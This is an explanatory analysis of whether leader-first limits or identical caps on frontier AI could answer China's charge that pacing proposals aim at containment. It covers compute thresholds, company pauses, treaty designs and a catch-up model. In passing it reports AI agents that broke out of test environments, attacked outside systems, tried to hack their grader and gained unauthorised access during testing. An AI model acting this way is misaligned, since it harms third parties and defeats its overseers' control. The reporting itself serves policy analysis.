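# Leader-first limits and identical caps on frontier AI as answers to the containment objection

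## What is the containment objection to limits on frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since at least 2023, researchers and company heads have proposed limits on its development, such as slowing it down, capping the size of new models, or pausing it outright. The containment objection is the charge that such limits are meant to stop trailing states (those whose developers are behind) from catching up with the leader. The United States currently leads, China is some months behind, and most other countries are much further back. Chinese officials, scholars and newspapers made the charge at length in September 2026, in reply to an essay by the head of an American AI company.

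### The exchange of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on developers to improve their models more slowly. Two things had persuaded him. First, AI systems had begun to do part of the work of building the next AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he thought this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI, a rival company, had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same defects could take over the internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would let researchers make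 such failures much less likely.

He called the remedy pacing, which meant deliberately developing AI more slowly than one could, without necessarily stopping. The plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so that they could check whether the company does what it claims. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law hinders such agreements. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that compliance can be verified. The New Indian Express opinion article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition within this last step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

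The plan also sought to hold China back. A Chinese lead, Amodei wrote, would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He wanted Washington to sell China neither powerful AI chips nor the machines that make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, adds that he asked for stronger protection against the theft of models and for measures against unauthorised distillation. Distillation means training a model on a rival's outputs, which gives a follower much of the rival's ability at a fraction of the cost.

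Amodei proposed a limited slowdown, writing that pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

Asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead are more compatible than they seem, though The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension between them. A leader that slows down gives up some of its lead, but it can slow down more if the follower has to slow down too, whether or not the follower consents. From Beijing's perspective, the problem is that China would bear part of the burden of American caution without having had a say in it.

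Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed Amodei within days. President Trump instead called the efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Chinese newspapers attacked the same idea that week as a trap for China.

### Motive, exclusion and lock-in

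China's Foreign Ministry gave the mildest of the Chinese replies. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should promote its open and inclusive development. He did not accuse anyone of containment in the remarks that newspapers reported, but China's state-run papers did. Their editorials are fairly good evidence of what Beijing is content for foreigners to read, but less reliable evidence of what Chinese negotiators would sign.

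The papers treated several complaints as one. They are worth separating because a change in a limit's design can answer one complaint without answering the others.

One complaint is about the companies' motives. A China Daily editorial of 14 September described the agreement between Amodei, Altman and Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, as The Straits Times reported in *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes a longer extract, which says the aims were to blunt China's advance, win favourable policy at home and keep investors enthusiastic. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a Global Times article, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep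 running."

This complaint is hard to rebut with arguments because no treaty wording can settle what its drafters privately want. Amodei's record supports either reading. He had already called for a chip ban and for action against distillation in an earlier dispute over open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), as Hindustan Times recounts in *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. A hostile reader can say that pacing presents an old policy under a new name, while a friendlier one can say that Amodei has had two worries for some time and put both into one essay. The evidence would have to come from conduct. Ma predicts that no company will actually slow down, and a leader that accepted a real loss before anybody else did would prove him wrong.

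Exclusion from rule-making is a separate grievance. China Daily compared the three companies' plan to a club whose members had written the rules before announcing the guest list, and added that a global framework "that excludes China is not quite global". The Global Times accused Amodei of wanting to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", in a passage that Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times also claimed that shutting China out of innovation would markedly raise the risk of errors and of losing control of AI, as the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*.

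This complaint has some merit. China enters Amodei's plan at the third step, after companies and democratic governments have agreed on standards among themselves, though he said the steps need not come strictly in order. This is also the easiest of the three complaints to address, because China could be invited earlier. China would bring its own proposals. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July, its ambassador there, Jia Guide, promoted China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

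The last complaint, about locking in an advantage, is the most fundamental. Xin Qiang, who studies American politics at Fudan University, warned against using AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages" or to hold other countries back (quoted in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Global Times). The day before, Chen Yixin, a senior Chinese security official, had published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. A China Daily editorial argued that curbs on chips and equipment had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models, so the Americans were moving on to software.

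Even if Amodei's motives were pure and China took part in the negotiations from the first day, a rule that held every country at its present level would keep the United States ahead for as long as it lasted. Critics can cite the essay itself, which discusses preserving the American lead.

Raising this objection does not mean denying that the technology is dangerous. On the day of the China Daily editorial, Chinese standards officials released an updated safety framework that notes a tendency towards recursive self-improvement in AI, the same process that alarmed Amodei. They wrote that whether its speed and direction may exceed human control "demands attention and vigilance". The editorial ended with a call for the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone". This matters because no redesign of a limit could win over Chinese officials if they thought the risk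 imaginary.

### Why limits usually count compute

Most proposals for a limit attach it to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP per second is a different quantity. It measures how fast a chip works, where FLOP measures the size of the whole job.) A common rule of thumb for large language models is

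training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens. It needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would finish the job in about 26 days.

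That imaginary model falls just short of a threshold that Anthropic has proposed for American law. The company's framework would impose testing and disclosure duties on developers that train with more than 10^25 FLOP and also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A threshold is a level at which a duty begins. A cap is harsher because it bars everyone from developing AI above a set level of compute or capability.

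Compute is practical to regulate. A developer can estimate it before a training run starts, whereas nobody knows quite what a model can do until it exists. It comes from physical chips that few companies can make, and inspectors or customs officers can count them. Compute also predicts capability fairly well, because models improve in roughly predictable ways as developers put more compute into training. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws.

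A ceiling in FLOP limits capability imperfectly, for two reasons. First, the compute needed for a given ability tends to fall as methods improve, which is why Anthropic wants its criteria reviewed at least once a year and an eventual move to thresholds based on capability. Second, developers can distill existing models. Hindustan Times quotes Amodei as saying that distillation lets China build much better models than its stock of chips would ordinarily allow. The ceiling therefore constrains a developer that has to discover how to do something more than one that can copy the result.

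Writing the limits in FLOP also creates a political difficulty. The American advantage is largest in compute, which the chip controls already target. A Chinese official has some reason to see a draft treaty written in FLOP as the chip controls in another form, even if its limits are the same for both countries.

### How far behind China is

The size of the American lead over China depends on what one measures. The most intuitive measure is capability lag, the number of months since American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at about six to seven months, and at 13 to 14 months if China could not follow close behind the Americans.

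The difference of about seven months is the benefit of what ChinaTalk calls drafting, a term from cycling for riding in another rider's slipstream. Drafting includes distillation, but a company a few months behind can also adopt efficiency gains that others have already proven, buy similar training material for less, and read the leader's research. Spies can steal secrets or whole models.

The gap looks much narrower on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Qi cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which puts the difference in overall performance between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, and notes that the two countries' models have traded first place on various rankings since early 2025. In the same article, JPMorgan's analysts judge that this summer's Chinese open-weight releases, including Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai,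 came close to the American frontier and are free to download and much cheaper to run.

The United States has far more compute than China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that it has ten times as much, and translates this into an advantage of one to two years. The estimate is old for this field (the essay discusses Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3), so the exact multiple is not reliable. The same essay expects China to do best at applying AI in factories, drones and robots, where a slightly weaker model in wide use may matter more than a better one in a data centre.

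These figures conflict less than they appear to. Percentage gaps on a test shrink as both models near the top of the scale, so a gap of 2.7 per cent may understate the difference in ability on harder work. A lag in months depends on which models are compared, and one counted from public releases leaves out models that American companies have not yet released. Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last, so a tenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of a year or two. ChinaTalk's figure for a China that could not follow falls inside that range. One plausible reading is that chips set the underlying distance between the two countries and drafting behind the leader roughly halves it. But these are two rough estimates from different dates, which may agree by accident, and neither is a direct measurement.

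The halving matters more to the containment objection than the exact number does. If Chinese progress depends partly on following the United States, an American slowdown would slow China too, even without a treaty or new export controls. The AI Futures Project makes this argument in *How to pace the US frontier*, and ChinaTalk's writer concludes that the United States could probably regulate on its own and keep its lead. This is more optimistic than Trump's view, and separate evidence is needed on how much time the lead provides.

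### Two designs that try to answer the objection

A leader-first design binds the leading developers or states before the rest. It can limit American companies now and others later, or impose duties that apply only to the largest developers. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy plans, suggests starting with domestic American regulation and then trying to widen it into international coordination; an earlier plan of theirs put the international agreement first. Because the leader accepts limits before asking others to, the design directly addresses the complaint about motive. Amodei's September plan follows this sequence in its first two steps, which bind only companies in democratic countries, but its burdens would not fall on the leader first, because the chip controls would affect China from the beginning.

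An identical cap sets the same limit for every party. A hypothetical example is a rule that no country may permit a training run above 10^26 FLOP. Such proposals often include a sunset clause, which ends the limit on a set date unless the parties renew it, or a relaxation condition, which states what must happen before they raise or lift it. An identical cap is easier to defend against the charge of exclusion because it singles out no country, provided that trailing states helped to write it. Its effects can still differ greatly between states. A state whose developers are already at the cap must stop scaling up, while one below it may continue until it reaches the cap, and a state with no advanced chips may lack the means to do what the cap permits.

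### Three tests

The first question about either design is whether trailing states could accept it, meaning that they would sign and keep complying once they had the means to do otherwise. Their interests differ. China might be content with a cap set at a level its own companies have nearly reached, while a country with no frontier developer might see the same cap as shutting out every country after China. Xi Jinping has called for a governance framework among the countries of the Global South, so Beijing would have to explain such a bargain to the governments it claims to speak for.

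The second test is the exposure of leaders, meaning what the leader risks by holding back. If a follower might overtake it openly, the relevant measure is catch-up time, or how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. If a rival might sign and secretly cheat, the relevant measure is the response window, or the time a state has to act before the rival's gain becomes decisive. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was the possibility that China and other adversaries would not slow down.

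The New Indian Express describes a formal version of that dilemma, in a preprint from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. The model has two players, and its result depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists. In the case that the researchers call Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to use the opening. By the newspaper's account, raising the harm that the laggard expects from a catastrophe ends Subversion in the model, but cutting its supply of chips does not. If that carries over to the real world, the Chinese safety framework of 14 September is better news for an American president than another round of export controls. This is one stylised model, and it does not show how strongly Chinese leaders hold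 the fears that their standards officials have written down.

The third test is how a limit affects the hierarchy. A limit may freeze the present ranking, narrow the gaps in it, or erase it, and each outcome has opponents. Xin objects to freezing it. Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, object to erasing it, warning that a slowdown or a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China. Amodei's plan scores well on exposure because the export controls guard the American lead, but this also made the plan easy for the Chinese papers to attack.

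## How could limits bind the leading developers first?

A limit could reach the leading developers first in four ways. The simplest is for companies to restrain themselves, as two American companies had briefly done by the time Ma Jihua predicted that none would actually slow down. A law can apply only above a size that few developers reach, and a treaty can give its parties different starting dates. A leading state can also take a first step alone and continue only if its rival reciprocates. In practice, the hard part is bringing in the next party, because if the limit only ever binds the leader, the leader has to accept being overtaken.

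### The company pauses of 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was the swarm in Amodei's essay. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from doing research jobs in which they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared those jobs one by one. For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding) on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026).

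The delays also reflected a second worry, about a model OpenAI was developing called Astra. OpenAI had said on 7 August that Astra might be able to break into well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such a risk.

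Anthropic paused part of its training after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause, covering only the higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning (the simulated settings in which a model practises). The company also suspended some cybersecurity tests. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August. An earlier freeze, in April, stopped changes to the environments for about a month but did not stop the training itself.

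OpenAI reported great expense and delays to its research, and it estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it monitors. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic described a halt to all training, and each was waiting for its own safeguards, not for other developers to act. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its own when most of its training was running again. A Chinese developer that wanted to respond in kind therefore had no offer to respond to. Anthropic distinguished pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs coordination that others can verify. It placed its own measures in the first category.

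In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme in which one developer's pause leads the others to pause too. Models are tested for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to design biological weapons. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and withholds related research. The developer, or an auditor who works for several developers, then notifies the others, and they stop the same activities. Work resumes once the developers have analysed the capability and put adequate safeguards in place. Participation could rest on public pressure alone, an agreement among developers, contracts with a common auditor, or law. Alaga and Schuett see antitrust law as a serious obstacle to the voluntary versions, and they leave open how bad a result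 must be to count as a failure.

The leader will usually be the first to build a model that fails, so it will usually stop first, but its rivals will have to stop almost immediately afterward. A follower would have to stop work on the model that was going to match the leader's, so the ranking would stay the same until the pause ended. That protects the leader, but it makes it harder to include China. Participants also have to keep frontier models closed, because nobody can restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded. China's strongest recent releases are open-weight, so its companies would have to give up the way they distribute their products.

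### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic made a stronger promise in 2023 than it did in August. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the 2023 policy was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. The stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

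Anthropic (2026) also gave some less flattering reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its public case for others to act. Politics had shifted towards competitiveness. Some of the safeguards that the old policy would require for later models might be impossible for one company to build. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre that studies AI governance, mentions the further justification that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause.

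The remaining part of Anthropic's promise to pause is a leader-first rule for a single company. It applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under a separate commitment, if every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, Anthropic will match their standard and delay until it does.

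The leader gives up little under the first commitment, because it ends before the leader loses its place. For the same reason, a follower gains only time to come closer. The company also judges for itself whether it leads, and because OpenAI is at about the same level, the condition may seldom hold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

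In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They expect, but do not pledge, that Anthropic would slow or pause if systems existed to verify that other developers at or near the frontier were doing the same, and those developers verifiably did so. They want several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They argue that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who is in front.

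The company whose chief executive became the best-known advocate of pacing had already declined twice in one year to go first alone. Its reasoning is coherent, though a Chinese reader may notice that it resembles what Ma said about the American companies.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement centred on this argument. In the extract printed in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, they wrote that each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They added that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to set the pace deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools so that slowing down would be an option, but they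 did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's Shengjia Zhao. They agreed on little beyond the text. In personal comments quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the companies to design the mechanisms before the government steps in. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the companies wanted Washington to provide a neutral body that would verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

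Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the competition between labs as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would rather both slow down than both race. If that describes frontier AI, developers will slow down only under an agreement that changes the payoffs, not because they are urged to.

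The letter treats companies and countries as parallel cases, but its description fits companies fairly well and countries less well. The leading American developers are close together, so one that stopped for half a year would expect to fall behind the others. The comparison is weaker for countries because China gains part of its speed from following the United States. An American law that slowed every American company at once would remove the pressure between them without any treaty.

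The claim also suits those who make it, because a company that does not want to slow down can sign a statement that it cannot do so alone. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The August pauses weaken the claim a little, since they show that a company can stop part of its training for weeks if it is frightened enough. But the letter's argument concerns a longer pause, which nobody has yet tried alone. Some American state lawmakers are tired of waiting for the federal government to act. In September, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

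### Thresholds that only the largest developers reach

A government can bind the leading developers without relying on volunteers by writing a law that applies only to training runs at or above a certain size. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes training compute of 10^26 FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. At the chip speed used in the earlier example, a run of that size would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips and 29 days on 100,000. Few organisations own or can rent 100,000 chips, so the law applies to a handful of companies without naming them. A smaller developer is covered automatically when it starts a run of that size.

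The laws governments have passed on this model do not cap anything. Anthropic's February announcement lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice among the rules that require frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. Belfield's survey of the field in 2024 found duties to notify the government of large training runs, describe security measures, report large data centres and share safety test results. A developer that does all this may still train a model as large as it can afford, and Belfield thinks compliance would be only a small part of development costs. These duties therefore leave the large developers' lead almost unchanged, so Beijing has no reason to count them as a sacrifice.

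Oversight could become a limit. Belfield suggests that developers might eventually need regulators' approval before starting a frontier training run, as companies do for rocket launches, and that regulators could refuse. Such a rule would bind the leader first. How long it did so would depend on whether the threshold for requiring approval changed.

Belfield's figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and he thinks a run ten thousand times larger is possible by 2030, which implies growth of about 3.7 times a year. If a follower's largest runs use a tenth of the leader's compute and grow at the same rate, the follower would cross any fixed threshold roughly 21 months after the leader, so a fixed threshold binds the leader first. But Belfield reports that governments intend to raise the threshold over time so that it continues to cover only a few systems. If it rises as fast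 as the leader's runs grow, a follower that stays ten times smaller never reaches it, and the limit may bind only the leader. A rising threshold is therefore better for trailing states, so the US Congress would be unlikely to attach a serious limit to it.

These are also national or regional laws, so a Chinese company that trains at home and sells nothing in the jurisdiction can ignore them. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would address this by letting a country import advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This would give other countries a strong reason to join. But the agreement builds openly on export controls that China already regards as containment, and a state that made enough chips of its own would have little reason to comply.

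Limits could also be based on rank instead of size. Willison (2026) proposed in June that whichever company has the top-ranked model should not use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. He says the frontier would then stand still by definition. That does not seem to follow, because the second company could use the leader's model to build a better one, which would move the frontier and shift the restriction to the new leader. Progress would continue at the speed of whoever was behind. Companies would also gain by scoring slightly below their best on whatever test decided the ranking. Still, of the proposals here, this one does the most to address the complaint about lock-in, particularly if "everyone else" includes Chinese developers. It also exposes the leader the most. Willison does not want self-improvement slowed, and he offered the idea as a test of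 whether people who say they want it slowed are serious.

### A treaty with staggered starts

A treaty can bind several states but apply to one of them first. The obvious way to do this is to give each party its own start date. A more flexible way is to use a trigger, a stated event that brings a party under the limit, such as its best model reaching a certain level.

Staggered start dates matter most when the duty is a standstill, which bars a party from developing a model more capable than the best it already has. Each party then stays at the level it has reached when its duty begins. If the limit is instead a single ceiling set at the leader's level, a follower's start date matters only if it is so late that the follower could pass the ceiling first.

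Suppose a treaty with three parties enters into force on 1 January 2027. The leader stops that day. The close follower is about seven months behind, the lower of ChinaTalk's two estimates for China, and the distant follower's largest runs use a thousandth of the leader's compute. Each follower must stop when its best model matches the leader's on agreed tests. All three report their large training runs and admit inspectors from the first day.

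| Party | What starts its standstill | Likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | The treaty's entry into force | 1 January 2027 |
| Close follower | Matching the leader's best model | 1 August 2027, or 1 March 2028 if it gains no speed from following |
| Distant follower | Matching the leader's best model | Spring 2032, if its compute grows at the rate Belfield expects for the largest runs |

One more date protects the leader. If the close follower has not come under the standstill by 1 September 2028, the leader's standstill ends. Without this clause, the follower could hide its best model, or have it do badly in the tests, and overtake the leader while the leader was still waiting.

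The trigger matters because nobody knows when the close follower will catch up. Suppose the treaty instead limited the follower from a fixed date, 1 January 2028. If it caught up in August 2027, it would have five months to pull ahead legally. If it needed until March 2028, the treaty would hold it two months short of the leader, and the complaint about lock-in would be correct. A fixed date is easy to check but depends on a forecast. A trigger needs no forecast, but it requires someone both sides trust to measure capability, which is difficult even when the developer cooperates. Anthropic's own testers, for example, could not always tell whether its models had crossed its thresholds.

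Judged by the three tests, the schedule gives a close follower most of what it could reasonably ask, because the follower ends level with the leader, which gives up its whole lead. Washington would be agreeing in writing to let China catch up, which Trump and Johnson say a slowdown would do by accident. The schedule also departs from the June statement, in which Anthropic wanted everyone to stop under the same conditions. A distant follower would still be allowed to advance, but it would need more than five years to catch the leader and at least four to catch the close follower, even if both stood still. In practice, the level its developers were trying to reach would probably have moved again by then.

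### A first move that waits for an answer

Negotiating such a treaty could take years. During the Cold War, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way around this problem in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT). One side announces a small conciliatory step and its date in advance, and invites the other to reply with a step of its own choosing. It then carries out the step on time, whether or not the other has promised anything. The rival must be able to check the step, and the first side must still be able to defend itself after taking it. The next step is larger if the rival reciprocates. If the rival exploits the opening, the first side responds only as firmly as needed to restore the balance.

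For frontier AI, the sequence might begin on 1 February 2027, when the United States announces that its companies will start no training run above 10^27 FLOP for 90 days from 1 March. It invites China to take a comparable step that outsiders can check. If China has admitted inspectors to its largest data centres by 30 May, the United States extends its limit for another 180 days and proposes a joint one. If China has done nothing, the limit lapses. Neither side needs a signed text at any point, and the United States can lose no more than three months unless it chooses to risk more.

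Osgood would have found this too impatient. He expected a suspicious rival to treat the first step as a trick, so he wanted the initiator to persist through a series of small steps before judging the response. Anthropic's June statement drew this kind of suspicion. Two weeks later, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier, at a valuation approaching a trillion dollars. But persisting through two unanswered rounds of 90 days would use up six months of a seven-month lead if the follower kept its full speed. Osgood was writing for a country whose nuclear arsenal would still deter an attack after several small concessions, and a lead in AI does not offer the same protection.

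Compliance is also harder to check. Favaro and Clark observe that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, so China could not be sure that an American pause was real, and the United States could not be sure of a Chinese reply. Early steps would probably have to be visible to outsiders, such as giving foreign evaluators access or selling chips. Relaxing the chip controls would be about the clearest signal Washington could send. If China did not respond, Washington could stop new shipments, though it could not recover the chips already delivered. Amodei's plan would tighten those controls instead.

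## How long can a leader hold back before a rival catches up?

In the imaginary treaty above, a close follower took seven months, the length of its lag, to catch up with a leader that had stopped. This assumes that the follower keeps its speed after the leader stops. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead models a follower that gets part of its progress from the leader and so slows down when the leader stops.

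### A follower that learns from the leader

The follower in the model advances in two ways. In any month,

follower's progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

Here δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning what the leader has already worked out. Gan calls this diffusion, which is roughly what ChinaTalk means by drafting. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes some of the ways it happens, such as researchers gossiping and changing jobs, and laboratories reconstructing a rival's invention from public information. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

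In symbols, the equation is

dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γ_B·t) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0),

where F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. The follower's own research starts at a speed set by a_B and grows at the rate γ_B as it installs more chips. The φ terms speed it up further as its models become good enough to help with research. The "max" sets diffusion to zero if the follower gets ahead. Capability runs from 0, for AI that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

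When the leader halts, own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever is left. Diffusion therefore fades. Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower has been keeping pace six months behind, and its own research runs at a constant speed. If it needs 12 months to catch the halted leader, Gan's formula gives these figures:

| Months since the leader halted | Gap left | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
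|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

After six months, the follower still has almost a third of the gap to close, and it is moving at less than half its original speed of 16.7 points a month. Had it kept that speed, it would have closed the gap by then.

The general result, for a gap G₀ and constant own research a, is

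catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

The quantity u compares diffusion with own research at the moment of the halt. The raw lead, meaning the capability lag in months, is G₀ / (a + δG₀). Dividing one by the other gives

catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

With almost no diffusion, the ratio is close to 1, so a leader six months ahead can hold back for about six months before the follower catches up. In the table, u is about 3.9 and the ratio is 2. Gan's main example is similar, except that the follower's own research accelerates. The follower starts six months behind, gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion, and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader.

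### Where the twelve months come from

The 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model. The AI Futures Project had put China's lag at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan took a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time as targets, then solved for the amount of diffusion consistent with both. The 81 per cent is inferred from those two estimates, and nobody has measured it. It is also sensitive to them. In the version with constant own research, a four-month lag would imply that 94 per cent of the follower's progress came from diffusion, while an eight-month lag would imply 58 per cent.

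Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research, and that a leader at full speed needs 18 months to go from 0 to 1 on the capability scale. The 18-month figure also comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario and does not claim that they estimate either country's capabilities.

For the follower to need a whole year, it must be weaker than China appears to be. At the same capability, the follower's research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's full speed in this scenario, which is what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would produce. But ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which puts China at about 6 per cent of the American level. By Gan's rule, a follower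 with that much compute would work at a quarter of the leader's speed. Gan finds that a slightly stronger follower, at 27 per cent, would catch up in 9.1 months.

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the leader's work, which implies an even stronger follower. In the model, a country that stayed that far behind unaided would have nearly half the leader's research capacity, and with some diffusion it would close a six-month gap in a little over seven months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. These are rough conversions between estimates made for different purposes, but they suggest that a year is near the optimistic end of how long the United States could hold back before a rival caught up.

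However, a follower that catches up may still not win. In Gan's main example, the follower overtakes a leader that waits 36 months, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. This is because the leader keeps installing chips while it waits, and the follower has nothing left to copy once it is ahead. The result would offer little reassurance if a temporary lead were enough to do lasting damage, or if the follower's own research were stronger than Gan assumes.

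### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that only slows down can keep its lead indefinitely, provided that it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. As the follower approaches, diffusion shrinks to nothing, and own research alone cannot carry it past. The gap settles at

(leader's speed − follower's own research) / δ.

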